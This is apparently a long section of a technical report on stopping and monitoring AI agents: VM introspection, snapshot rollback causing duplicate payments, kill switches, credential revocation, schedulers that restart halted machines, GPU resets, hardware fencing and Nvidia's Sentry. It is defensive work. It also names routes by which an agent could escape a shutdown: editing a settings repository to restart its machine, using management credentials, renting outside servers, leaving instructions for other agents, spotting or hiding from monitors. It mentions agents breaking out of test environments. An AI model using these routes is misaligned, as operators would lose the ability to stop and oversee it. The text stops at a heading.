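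The best evidence of an agent's purpose is usually the text that passes between the harness and the model. If the harness runs inside the guest, the hypervisor may be able to find some of this text in memory. If the harness runs elsewhere, as in Anthropic's redesigned service, the guest may contain only commands and their results. Even the full text might not reveal the agent's purpose, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its choice. The model's internal calculations happen on another server. They are also harder to interpret than a kernel's memory, because Linux developers publish the layout of their data structures and nobody has a comparable guide to the numbers inside a large model.

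Sharma and Shah argue that operators need a record of what the agent observed, which action it proposed, what the policy allowed, which tool ran and what happened next. Measurements of processor and memory use can't provide this record. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tries to connect an agent's purpose with its actions. The tool intercepts the agent's encrypted exchanges with the model, records kernel events, and uses a second language model to help relate the exchanges to the events.

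AgentSight and *Agent-Warden* (2026) both work outside the agent's own code but inside the operating system's kernel. *Agent-Warden* tracks the files that an agent's processes use and assumes that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. That assumption would be unsafe inside `agent-vm`, where the agent has administrator rights. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, 2026) also records system calls from within the agent's environment. It checks them against fixed rules instead of asking a language model to judge them, partly because text in a tool's output could mislead the model.

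*Tracekit Box* keeps its controls on the host, out of reach of an agent with full rights in the guest. However, a door can record only what passes through it. If the coding agent deletes its own test results, for example, the door doesn't record it because nothing leaves the machine. *Tracekit Box* accepts this limitation because an action has to pass through a door before it can cause harm outside the machine.

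There seem to be no published figures yet for how often a monitor outside the guest's operating system catches harmful behaviour by AI agents, or how much it slows them down. *Tracekit Box* leaves performance measurements and tests with adversarial agents to future work. For now, the case for such monitors rests mainly on their resistance to tampering and on older experiments such as Livewire.

### Snapshots, rollback and a payment made twice

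A full snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's memory, processor state, simulated devices and disk at one moment. Rolling back means restoring such a copy. Agent developers use snapshots to recover from errors and to try several approaches from the same starting point. Some tools save only files, so after a rollback any running programs no longer match the restored files. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that one files-only method, saving a Docker container and restarting it, takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds to save and between 1 and 10 seconds to restore. The DeltaBox system aims to save and restore both files and running programs within milliseconds.

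In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same 347 tasks on five systems that save and restore agents. With E2B, a service that takes snapshots of whole machines, the restored internal state was always complete and consistent. LangGraph, which saves the agent's progress but not its files, restored incomplete state in 300 of the 347 tasks. Even with E2B, however, in 55 tasks the restored state depended on something outside the machine that had since changed, and in 175 the agent's next steps differed from the original ones in a way that could affect the outcome.

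A perfect snapshot is not enough when an agent can make payments. Suppose the company lets its agent pay a $300 hosting bill from an account containing $2,000. The harness also runs in `agent-vm`, so a snapshot includes the agent's record of its work.

| Time | Event | Bill, according to the guest | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The host takes a snapshot | Unpaid | $2,000 |
| 10:01 | The agent pays the bill | Paid | $1,700 |
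| 10:02 | A fault occurs and the host restores the snapshot | Unpaid | $1,700 |
| 10:03 | The agent pays the bill again | Paid | $1,400 |

The restore at 10:02 returns every byte of the guest to its earlier state, as designed, but the snapshot does not include the bank's computer. If the harness instead kept its log on another machine, the log would show the payment, while the files in `agent-vm` would still list the bill as unpaid.

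Banks and payment services often prevent duplicate payments by asking for a unique reference with each payment. If a program repeats a request with the same reference, the service does not pay again. This may fail when an AI agent is restored to an earlier state, because the model can generate a new reference for the same payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank and an agent whose conversation they could return to an earlier point. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers restored only the conversation, but restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot taken before the agent chose its reference would create the same risk. The harness can prevent this by generating the reference itself and storing it outside the state being rolled back.

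Changing when the agent saves its progress does not stop it from repeating or skipping actions after an interruption. Wu and colleagues built 96 test workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the agent acted before saving, recovery failed in 90 of the 96, typically because the agent could repeat the action. When it saved before acting, recovery failed in 93, because the agent could skip an action it had never taken. They recommend that the outside service help by supporting transactions, guarding against duplicates or keeping a lasting record of each action.

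Many actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reliably undone. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes automatic rollback for an agent's local environment, recommends human approval before irreversible actions outside it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) suggests linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that staff who later find a bad record can trace what they need to correct. The same survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

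### Holding output until a checkpoint is safe

The hypervisor can help by keeping messages from leaving until it has saved the state that produced them. Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues (2008), in *Remus*, built a system that does this for machines running under Xen. Its purpose is to keep a virtual machine available if the physical computer beneath it fails. Remus divides time into short periods and repeats four steps:

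1. Pause the guest and copy whatever has changed in its memory and processor state to a buffer.
2. Let the guest continue, and send the copy to a second computer.
3. Wait for the second computer to confirm that it has the complete checkpoint, including any changes to the disk.
4. Release the network messages that the guest produced before the pause.

Remus keeps the restored guest's state consistent with what has happened outside it. Suppose the pauses come every 25 milliseconds, and the guest sends a payment request 10 milliseconds after one of them. Remus holds the request until the second computer confirms the next checkpoint, which begins at 25 milliseconds and is confirmed at 35. If the first computer fails at 30 milliseconds, the request has never left, and the second computer resumes from a state in which the guest has not yet sent it. If the first computer fails at 40 milliseconds,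 the request may have reached the bank, but the guest resumes from a state that records the request as sent.

This guarantee holds only if the operator restores the latest checkpoint. Restoring one from an hour ago brings back the original problem, because Remus has released an hour of messages since then.

Frequent checkpoints are expensive. Cully and colleagues measured how much longer it took to compile the Linux kernel:

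| Checkpoints per second | Extra time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 30 | 80% |
| 40 | 103% |

Programs that depend on quick network replies slowed down more. A web server benchmark ran at a little over a quarter of its normal speed, mostly because Remus held back its output. The benchmark also changed memory so quickly that Remus averaged only about 23 checkpoints per second when set to 40. Cully and colleagues suggested throttling the guest when it changes too much memory, but they had not built this. The measurements come from 2008 computers, so the percentages would probably differ on current hardware.

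Remus releases a virtual machine's outgoing messages once a second computer has a copy of the checkpoint. It does not examine the messages, and it copies any software errors to the backup. To control an agent, an operator would need to add another condition for releasing each message, such as approval from a monitor or a person. Staff could then stop a payment, but they could not wait to see how the whole task turned out. The agent needs the bank's reply before it can continue, and the bank can't reply to a request that the host is still holding.

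### What to check before restarting a saved machine

Before restoring `agent-vm`, the company has to establish that the problem began after the snapshot was taken. If an intruder or the agent had already installed a harmful program by then, restoring the snapshot will bring it back. Staff can compare the snapshot's date with logs kept outside the guest and use introspection to help examine the saved memory. If they cannot tell when the problem started, it is safer to build a new machine from a trusted image.

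Staff then need a list of everything the agent did outside the machine since the snapshot. The bank's records, mail logs and database logs are better sources than the restored guest, which no longer has its own records from that period. Staff should correct or complete any half-finished work and give the agent a record of what has already happened before it acts again.

Passwords, access keys and approvals need separate attention because a restored machine may again hold a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a single-use approval. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. The company should cancel the old credentials and issue new ones, especially if the old ones may have leaked.

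After a rollback, an agent's earlier checks may no longer apply. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the old files but leaves the newer record in place, the agent could release the malicious version as verified. They also found many references in saved agent state whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most often the word "now". Staff should repeat important tests and replace such references with exact dates and versions.

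If an operator restores the same snapshot more than once, each copy may start with the same network identity and random number generator state, which could lead two machines to produce identical secret keys. The operator needs to give each copy a new network identity and reseed its generator. The operator also needs to confirm that the original machine has stopped, or two copies of the agent may work on the same task.

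Staff should first start the restored virtual machine with the network disconnected and the harness unable to send commands. If possible, they should load the snapshot paused and set these restrictions before the guest runs its first instruction. They can then correct the clock, replace credentials and inspect running programs before the agent regains access to anything outside the virtual machine.

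## What keeps running after one virtual machine stops

Ending `agent-vm` stops every program inside it. But the harness and the model may run elsewhere, and the agent may already have passed work to other machines. Suppose the harness runs on its own server, and the coding agent has started a script in `agent-vm` that emails customers in small batches. The agent has also given part of the debugging to a second agent, which has its own virtual machine, and scheduled a nightly job with the company's code-hosting service. The company has several ways to stop the agent, and each one leaves something running.

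### Five switches

| Switch | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the tool machine | The email script and everything else in `agent-vm` | The harness and the model, which can act through another machine; the second agent; the nightly job |
| End the harness | The agent's requests to the model and its new tool commands | The email script; the second agent; the nightly job |
| Cut the path to the model | New decisions by that model for this agent | The email script; the nightly job; a harness that can switch to another model |
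| Stop the model servers | Decisions for every agent that depends on those servers | Scripts and jobs already started; agents that use other servers |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that rely on those credentials | Computation inside `agent-vm`; work that other services have already accepted; access through other credentials |

Shutting down the tool machine stops the email script partway through the customer list. The harness then reports the tool failure to the model, which may request another machine and get one almost at once. Agent Sandbox, for example, is an add-on to Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers. It can keep a pool of ready-made environments and give one to an agent immediately (Kubernetes, 2026).

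A model server does nothing for an agent between requests, so ending the harness also ends that agent's use of the model. The email script keeps running because it no longer depends on the harness or the model. If the hosting service can start a new harness from the session log, as Anthropic's can, the operator also has to close the session to keep the agent from restarting.

Pressing "cancel" in the harness stops less than ending the harness's process does. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that a tool's action could still take effect after a framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. This can happen when the framework runs the tool in a separate thread. Cancelling makes the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread runs until it finishes.

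The company can cut the path to the model by blocking the model's address in a firewall or in a network card with its own processor (a DPU). The block has to cover every model the harness can use. Cutting the path can also trigger new activity. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Such programs have legitimate uses, such as letting a backup take over from a crashed machine. Lu recommends disabling the triggered task before stopping the agent. If staff don't know whether such a program exists, they can cut the path and end the tool machine at the same moment, which removes any copy of the program inside that machine.

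A company that buys access to a model cannot stop the model's servers, but the provider can. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to govern AI models in use, says a provider can limit the rate of requests, suspend a customer or workspace, retire a model version, or shut down the platform. It found partial versions of these measures at four vendors. Suspending the customer is the most useful measure here, because retiring a version normally involves advance notice and affects everyone who uses it. Even if one provider shut down completely, other models would remain available. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of a company that monitors agents, said a universal kill switch is nearly impossible to build today.

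### What revoking credentials leaves open

If the email script uses a password for the company's mail service, revoking that password stops the emails even though the script keeps running, which is useful when the operator can't reach the machine. However, this blocks only requests that the mail service checks against the revoked password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that some systems check permissions only at startup. Such a system could keep acting on an old "allow" decision after the company withdraws the permission.

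The nightly job raises a different problem because another service has already accepted it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that appears to succeed. The controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request and revokes the agent's token, and the process exits. But a queue elsewhere had already accepted a message, and a worker there can still act on it.

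Zhu and Wang tested this with simulated services and an action scheduled before the stop. In two runs the controller only cancelled the task, and in one it only withdrew the agent's authority at its source. The action went through in all three. In two further runs, the service that would perform the action also had a rule to refuse anything that relied on the withdrawn authority, and it rejected the action. The tests were small, but they show why the company has to contact the code-hosting service and not just delete the agent's login. They also warn against ending everything the agent has touched, because a shared worker may have valid instructions from another team.

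The second agent may hold credentials of its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls on agents, says that cancelling the first credential should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents. It also reports that Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones. This protects the company if somebody has stolen an old credential, but it also gives the restarted agent working credentials again.

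Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a revocation message fails to arrive. If each token lasts 15 minutes and the issuer stops renewing at 14:00, a token issued at 13:58 will expire at 14:13. An agent can do a lot in those 13 minutes, so expiry can only supplement revocation. Expiry also works only if the agent cannot renew the token through another route.

After an incident, the company must decide what to do with the agent's identity, the account its credentials belong to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity may stay registered, and other systems may still trust it, after the company revokes its session. It recommends removing the identity and notifying every outside organisation that accepts it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead recommends marking an agent as suspended or retired so that its audit records survive.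 The company can do both by removing all access and keeping the records in a separate log.

### GPUs that keep working during a pause

Suppose the company runs an open model itself, in a virtual machine called `model-vm` on a server with a graphics processor (GPU). The company now controls the hypervisor beneath the model, but pausing `model-vm` may not pause the GPU.

With passthrough, the guest's driver sends commands straight to the GPU. The driver places a list of commands in memory, and the GPU fetches them, runs them and writes the results back. The GPU uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write memory without help from the main processor. When the host pauses the virtual processors, the driver can't add new commands, but the GPU can finish those it already has. This might take a fraction of a second for one step of a language model, but a GPU program that loops forever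 could continue until something resets the GPU.

If the GPU writes to the guest's memory while the operator is copying it as evidence, the copy will mix data from different moments. The copy will also lack the contents of the GPU's own memory, which holds the model's weights and working data for conversations in progress. Some network cards create a similar problem because they let another computer read or write the guest's memory without involving the guest's processors.

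The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which memory a device can reach by translating the addresses the device uses through tables that the host controls. If the host has given `model-vm` 64 GB, those tables cover that memory, and the IOMMU blocks the GPU from writing to the hypervisor's memory. Without this protection, software in the guest could use the GPU to take over the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes how VFIO, the part of Linux that handles passthrough, uses the IOMMU to give guests direct access to devices safely.

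The IOMMU does not stop a device from computing. If the host removed all of the GPU's entries from the IOMMU's tables, the GPU would lose access to the server's memory but could keep computing with data in its own memory. Devices in one enclosure may also be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU, according to older Linux kernel documentation. Linux therefore isolates such devices as a group, which the operator should not split between guests.

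QEMU can stop some passthrough devices along with the guest. QEMU's *VFIO device migration* describes code that changes a device's state when the virtual machine stops running. The code exists mainly to move virtual machines between hosts, and it works only with devices that support such moves. Many GPUs assigned whole to a guest do not support them. During a move, QEMU first keeps each device from starting exchanges with other devices, then stops it completely, so that no device writes to one that has already stopped.

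If the GPU lacks this support, the operator can force the virtual machine to stop. When the QEMU process ends, Linux stops the GPU from starting memory transfers, removes its access through the IOMMU and tries to reset it. A clean reset has to end running GPU programs, discard queued commands and return the device to a known state. Before another guest uses the GPU, the operator also needs to make sure its memory has been cleared, because a reset does not always erase it.

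Some devices can reset one function without disturbing anything else, but this feature is optional. Without it, the host may have to reset every device on the same connection or restart the whole server. Some GPUs respond again only after the server loses power, and GPUs joined by fast links may have to be reset together.

Sharing a GPU makes it harder to stop one guest cleanly. Some GPUs can divide their hardware into partitions, and the host may be able to reset one partition alone. Others let guests take turns, so the host's GPU software has to remove one guest's work without affecting the rest. If the GPU hangs, a full reset interrupts every guest that uses it. An operator who expects to stop a model at short notice therefore has a reason to give it a whole GPU, despite the cost.

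### Why stopped machines restart

Large systems lose machines to faults every day, so operators use schedulers to replace them. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens the method to a thermostat. A controller repeatedly checks the current state against the desired state and acts to make them match. If the company asks for three tool machines and an operator shuts one down, the controller counts two and starts another, because it can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a fault.

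KubeVirt, an extension that runs virtual machines under Kubernetes, keeps one record of the virtual machine the company wants and another of the instance now running. If someone deletes only the running instance, KubeVirt can therefore create a new one within moments. Whether it does depends on a setting called the run strategy. According to KubeVirt's *Run Strategies*, `Always` restarts the virtual machine after any stop, including a shutdown from inside it. `Manual` leaves starting and stopping to the operator. `Halted` stops any running instance and keeps the virtual machine off.

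The operator should change the desired state first and stop the machine afterwards. If staff also want to preserve the guest's memory, going directly to `Halted` would destroy it. They can instead:

1. Change the run strategy from `Always` to `Manual`, which leaves the guest running but turns off automatic restarts.
2. Cut the network, pause the guest and copy its memory and disk.
3. Change the strategy to `Halted`, which ends the guest.
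4. Check that no new instance has appeared, on this host or any other.

KubeVirt's stop command changes the `Always` run strategy to `Halted`, so it is safe when nobody needs the guest's memory. But it leaves `Manual` and `RerunOnFailure` unchanged, and `RerunOnFailure` restarts a guest after certain faults, such as a host crash. Operators who set `Halted` explicitly don't have to remember these differences.

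Reducing a group's desired number of machines from three to two may stop a healthy machine and leave the suspect one running. The operator should first remove the suspect machine from the group, typically by changing the label that the controller uses to identify the group's members. The controller will then start a replacement. If the fault lies in the agent's instructions or model, the replacement will probably have it too, and the operator should set the desired number to zero.

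A second control loop may sit above the first. Many companies store their desired settings in a code repository, and a program copies those settings to the live system every few minutes. If an operator sets a machine to `Halted` by hand, this program may change it back, so the operator has to change the repository or suspend the copying to keep it halted. A coding agent that can edit the repository could restart its own machine without contacting the scheduler.

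Even cutting the power to a host may not stop a virtual machine permanently. Red Hat's *Virtual machine recovery from node failures* explains that a virtual machine's run strategy controls whether it restarts after a host fails. A company might cut the power because a processor core is stuck running a guest, and then find the same guest booting on another server.

In Agent Sandbox, Kubernetes restarts a container by default whenever it exits. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* warns that this can produce "zombie sandboxes", which keep running after their work is finished. A timer that deletes a sandbox after it finishes never starts, because the sandbox never counts as finished. Operators can instead set a fixed shutdown time, which works under every restart rule. Another option replaces a failed environment and reconnects its old storage. If the replacements keep failing, the wait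 before each new one starts at 5 seconds and doubles each time, up to 5 minutes. An operator who checks only once, during a wait, could therefore miss the next replacement.

Restoring a snapshot can change these settings too. Red Hat's *[4.20] VM runStrategy changes after VM Restore* describes a bug in versions 4.18 and earlier of its virtualization product. If a virtual machine was running, restoring its snapshot changed its run strategy from `Manual` or `RerunOnFailure` to `Always`. Red Hat has fixed the bug, but staff should still check the run strategy after any restore.

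### Copies, moved machines and leftover files

Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another host. The source host copies the machine's memory while the machine runs, then pauses it briefly to send the last changes before the destination resumes it. If an operator sends a stop command to the source just after the handover, the source may report that the machine is no longer running, even though it is running on the destination. The operator should block new migrations, cancel any current one or let it finish, and then check the machine's location in the management system. Taking a host out of service often triggers automatic migration, so doing this to a suspect host could move the agent to a healthy one.

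Saved copies need similar care. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* presents pausing a long-running agent and resuming it on another server as a useful feature. After an incident, the same snapshot could restore the agent with its programs and conversation history intact. Staff should list the snapshots, backup copies and machine templates made since the problem may have begun, and prevent automated systems from using them.

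Files can outlast every machine that used them. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* shows how an operator can delete a sandbox, keep its disk and attach it to a new sandbox, which can then read the earlier files. If the coding agent has left a harmful program on that disk, the new sandbox may run it. Files in shared storage can also carry instructions to other agents, as happened when agents under test at OpenAI left messages for one another in July 2026. The company should disconnect such storage, keep it for investigation and give any replacement machine a clean disk.

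The hardest parts to find are outside the company. The agent might have opened an account with another cloud provider, rented a server there and started a copy of its work. The company's hypervisor doesn't control that server, and staff may need the provider's help to close the account. They may be able to discover the account through billing records and outgoing network logs. If the agent used someone else's account, the company may have no record of it.

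Lu recommends keeping a protected record of everything the agent starts or delegates, and the permissions involved, while the agent is working. A shutdown controller can then use the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be safe. Afterwards, a separate verifier should look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Zhu and Wang would allow this verifier three results: stopped, not stopped and undetermined. If the code-hosting service does not respond, for example, the result is undetermined, however long the company waits.

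### Who can undo a stop

The management plane consists of the interfaces, schedulers and credentials that operators use to start, stop and move virtual machines. Anyone with the right credentials can reverse a stop with an ordinary command. In KubeVirt, starting a machine set to `Halted` changes its strategy to `Always`, so a single command restarts the guest and restores automatic restarts. An agent that can send that command can reverse a stop without escaping its virtual machine.

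Designs chosen for convenience can give agents such access. Google Cloud's *Trigger Agent Sandbox snapshots from inside a cluster* describes how to set up a program that runs in the same cluster (the group of computers that Kubernetes manages together) as the sandboxes it creates, pauses and resumes. The program has its own service account, an identity meant for software. An agent that could run commands in the program's container might be able to use that account. Developers create a similar risk when they run a coding agent on a laptop already logged in to the company's cloud service, because the agent may be able to use every permission the developer has.

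The safest approach is to keep management credentials off every machine where the agent can run code. The company can run the scheduler's controls in a separate account or cluster and block the tool machine's network access to them. Cloud servers can often request credentials from a local service without a password, so the company should either give `agent-vm` no cloud permissions or block its access to that service. Kubernetes places a service account token in many containers by default, and the operator should turn this off for agents.

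An agent may still need outside access to do its work. Anthropic provides this access through a proxy. When the agent asks for a tool, the proxy fetches the credential from a protected store and makes the request itself, so neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential. One reason Anthropic gives is that someone with stolen tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. An agent can still misuse any action the proxy permits, so the proxy should not offer actions that start machines or change their settings.

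The company can also let an automatic monitor stop virtual machines but not start them, because KubeVirt treats the two as different operations. The monitor must also lack permission to edit a virtual machine's settings, since changing `Halted` to `Always` would start the machine without a start command. An attacker who took over this monitor could shut down healthy machines but not restart a stopped agent. The company might also require two people to approve a restart after a security incident, and record every start command in a log that neither the agent nor the monitor can alter.

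Staff can test these restrictions on a disposable copy of `agent-vm`. They log in with the agent's rights, collect every credential they can find and try to restart a stopped machine. They should repeat the test from the harness, since a tool machine with no credentials offers little protection if the harness can start another machine.

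## Hardware controls beneath the hypervisor

If code from `agent-vm` escapes and takes over the host, the company can no longer rely on the hypervisor to stop it. The host could ignore `virsh destroy` and still report `agent-vm` as "shut off". The command can also fail without any attack, for example when a guest traps a processor core. In either case, the company needs a control that doesn't run on the host's processor.

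Data centres already have several such controls so that staff can restart broken servers remotely. Most act on the whole server, so they also affect every other guest on it. Only whoever runs the hardware can use them, so a company that rents a cloud server has to rely on its provider. Suppose instead that the company owns the server beneath `agent-vm`.

### From the network card to the power outlet

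The control nearest the host is a DPU, a network card with its own processor and operating system. If all of the server's traffic passes through it, the card can block a single connection, all traffic for one virtual machine, or all traffic for the server. Blocking traffic leaves the host's memory intact, which helps investigators, but it also leaves the host's programs running. The operator has to configure the card so that the host cannot change the card's settings. Nvidia calls this "Zero-Trust" mode on its BlueField cards.

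The server's main board usually holds a separate small computer, the baseboard management controller. It has its own operating system and often its own network port, and it stays on when the server is off. Staff use it to switch the server on and off remotely. Redfish, a standard interface for these controllers, offers both `GracefulShutdown`, which a compromised host can ignore, and `ForceOff`, which cuts power to the main processors.

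If the controller doesn't respond, the operator can turn off the server's outlet. Many racks contain power strips with outlets that staff can switch over a network. Servers often have two power supplies on separate outlets, and both outlets must be off at the same time. Many racks built for AI feed all their servers from shared power shelves, so the servers don't have their own outlets. Some also contain batteries, which can keep the servers running for minutes after the supply to the rack fails.

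The operator can also disconnect the server by disabling its port on the network switch or unplugging its network cables. Unplugging needs no working software, but somebody has to reach the rack and find every cable. If they also unplug the management controller, they can no longer cut the power remotely.

The table gives rough speeds for equipment that is working normally.

| Control | Speed | Precision | State preserved | Shared dependencies |
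|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPU | Milliseconds, according to Nvidia | One connection, one virtual machine or the whole server | Memory and disk | The server's power supply; the card's firmware; management accounts |
| Management controller | Seconds | Whole server | Disk only | Standby power; controller firmware; management network |
| Switched outlet | Seconds, unless batteries take over | One server, or a whole rack | Disk only | The outlet's firmware; often the same management network |
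| Switch port | About a second | One server or a group | Memory and disk | The switch's firmware; often the same management network |
| Pulled cable | Minutes or longer | One server | Memory and disk | Someone with access to the building |

As with a single virtual machine, staff should normally cut the network first and the power last, so that they can copy the memory in between. However, a compromised hypervisor could falsify a copy made through its own tools.

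The operator should then make sure the server stays off. Many servers have a setting that starts them automatically when power returns, so switching an outlet back on could restart the host and its guests. The operator can change this setting through the management controller, or leave the outlets off until someone has removed the disks.

### How clusters confirm that a server is off

Operators of server clusters have used these controls for decades on servers that stop responding. Suppose the web shop's customer database runs on server A, with server B as a backup, and both can write to the same disk. The servers regularly send each other short messages. If A's messages stop, B cannot detect whether A has crashed or only lost its network connection. If B takes over while A is still writing, the two can corrupt the database.

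Pacemaker, a widely used open-source cluster manager, handles this by "fencing" the silent server. Administrators also call the method STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". The usual sequence is:

1. The remaining servers check that they form a majority, or use another rule to decide which side may act.
2. One of them tells A's management controller to cut the power.
3. It waits for confirmation that the power is off.
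4. B starts the database.

If the confirmation doesn't arrive, Pacemaker by default leaves the database stopped. The shop loses sales, but its records stay intact. The confirmation can fail to arrive when A loses all power, because A's controller loses power too and can't send it. Administrators therefore often add a second method, such as switched outlets. If a server has two power supplies, the cluster must turn off both outlets before turning either one back on, or the server will never lose power.

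The host's configuration can delay or prevent a shutdown through the controller. Red Hat's guidance for clusters warns that if the host responds to the controller's signal by attempting a clean shutdown, as it might when someone presses the power button, turning it off may take four seconds or more. A frozen host may not turn off at all. Administrators avoid this by disabling the clean shutdown response, so that the signal cuts the power immediately.

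The company can apply the same rule to a suspect agent by treating a silent host as active until something outside it confirms that it is off. The outlet's power meter can help confirm this, since a running server may draw hundreds of watts and a server on standby only a few. The company should also set the fencing action to "off" instead of the usual "reboot", which returns a faulty server to service.

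Clusters provide good evidence that this kind of control works on servers that have failed by accident, but less evidence that it works against an intruder who has taken over the host and is trying to keep it running.

### Nvidia's Sentry

Nvidia has proposed a system called Sentry, which uses a DPU specifically to monitor and stop AI agents. Nvidia (2026) announced it on 28 September 2026 as part of its Open Agent Safety Platform, after several AI developers had reported agents breaking out of test environments. The platform also includes OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes. OpenShell enforces its rules on the server where the agent runs, while Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, Nvidia's latest DPU.

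In Nvidia's reference design, agents run on servers with its Vera processors, and each server can reach the model only through the BlueField-4 card. In a second post, from October, Nvidia (2026) explains that the card can therefore inspect an agent's exchanges with the model without relying on the agent's reports. The post names two main components. DOCA Tower is a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can inspect it in both directions. DOCA Argus uses introspection to read the memory of the container or microVM where the agent runs.

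Suppose the company moves its coding agent to such a server and lets it read a code repository but not change it. An attempt to write to the repository would go roughly as follows:

1. The request leaves the server through the BlueField-4, where Tower intercepts it.
2. Tower decrypts the request so that it can read the contents.
3. Tower compares the request with the company's policy rules.
4. Argus supplies information about the program that sent the request.
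5. Sentry blocks the request and records it. If the rules call for it, Sentry also quarantines the agent.

According to an AI-generated summary that Nvidia publishes with the October post, Tower evaluates requests using Open Policy Agent, which is an open-source program for checking rules, not an AI agent. The summary adds that a rule can require an approved container or an approved list of software components. Specialised AI models can also look for changes in the agent's behaviour before or after a message goes through.

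To read encrypted traffic, Tower has to end the agent's encrypted connection at the card and open another to the destination. This gives Sentry access to the text exchanged with the model, but it also exposes unencrypted passwords and private data on the card, making the card a valuable target for attackers. Nvidia describes Sentry as beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge", but a program in the guest might notice the proxy because the connection's security certificate would not come from the model's provider.

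Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes Argus in more detail, but for the older BlueField-3. Argus examines selected parts of a server's memory and reports new processes, the programs and libraries in use, and connections that give an outsider a command line. It also computes a hash of each running program, a short value that changes if the program's code changes. Argus doesn't need the host's cooperation or any software installed on it.

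Nvidia says that the DPU keeps monitoring and enforcing its rules even if the host is compromised. This claim is more plausible for network traffic than for memory. The DPU handles every packet the host sends through it, but a device's access to host memory normally depends on the IOMMU, which the host controls. A compromised host might therefore hide memory from Argus. An independent test should include a host whose kernel is already compromised.

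Whether the card is the "only path to the model" also depends on how the operator has wired the system. WWT, a company that builds data centre systems, notes that traffic between GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections doesn't cross a DPU. Traffic also bypasses the BlueField-4 when operators use InfiniBand, another kind of network, for large training runs, although Argus still collects some information about it. If the harness ran on the same server as the model, its requests might never reach the card. Sentry fits best when the agent and the model are on separate servers connected only through the card.

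### The claim of containment in milliseconds

Nvidia says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes only blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication. Those actions alone would not end a script the agent had already started.

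A network card can start dropping traffic within milliseconds, but deciding when it should is harder. Checking a fixed rule, such as a ban on writing to a repository, needs very little computation. Judging whether an agent has drifted from its task may need another AI model, which takes longer. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, an Nvidia executive said that the security company CrowdStrike had cut the running time of one of its decision models to 50 milliseconds on specialised Nvidia hardware. That model is not part of Sentry, but its running time suggests that "milliseconds" may describe how long it takes to enforce a decision, excluding the time needed to reach it.

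During a delay of just 5 milliseconds, a server sending data at 10 gigabits per second can transmit about 6 megabytes, enough to hold a list of many thousands of customers. Blocking a forbidden request before it leaves is therefore much safer than detecting it afterwards and quarantining the agent.

There seems to be no published test method for the claim and no independent test of Sentry. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* also noted the lack of detail at launch. A useful test would state when timing starts, how busy the server is, what kind of violation the agent commits, and which of the agent's activities have stopped when timing ends. Nvidia also claims that its DPU software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than some software-only methods, but this ratio doesn't give the actual delay.

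Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an adversarial experiment Nvidia ran on OpenShell. Agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, but it does not show how Sentry would perform if OpenShell or the host failed.

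Few companies could use Sentry at launch. HotHardware reported that it was available only on Nvidia's own servers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes it as an optional layer. More than 100 organisations were working with the wider platform, but they could do that with OpenShell alone, which also runs on other companies' processors.

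The necessary hardware has since become more common. In December 2026, Nvidia announced a server that includes a BlueField-4 card. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell the server. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks also contain the card, and MarketBeat reports that Nvidia was then producing more than 1,000 of them per month. However, a company that buys a server with a BlueField-4 still has to set up Sentry and write its rules.

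### Amazon's Nitro

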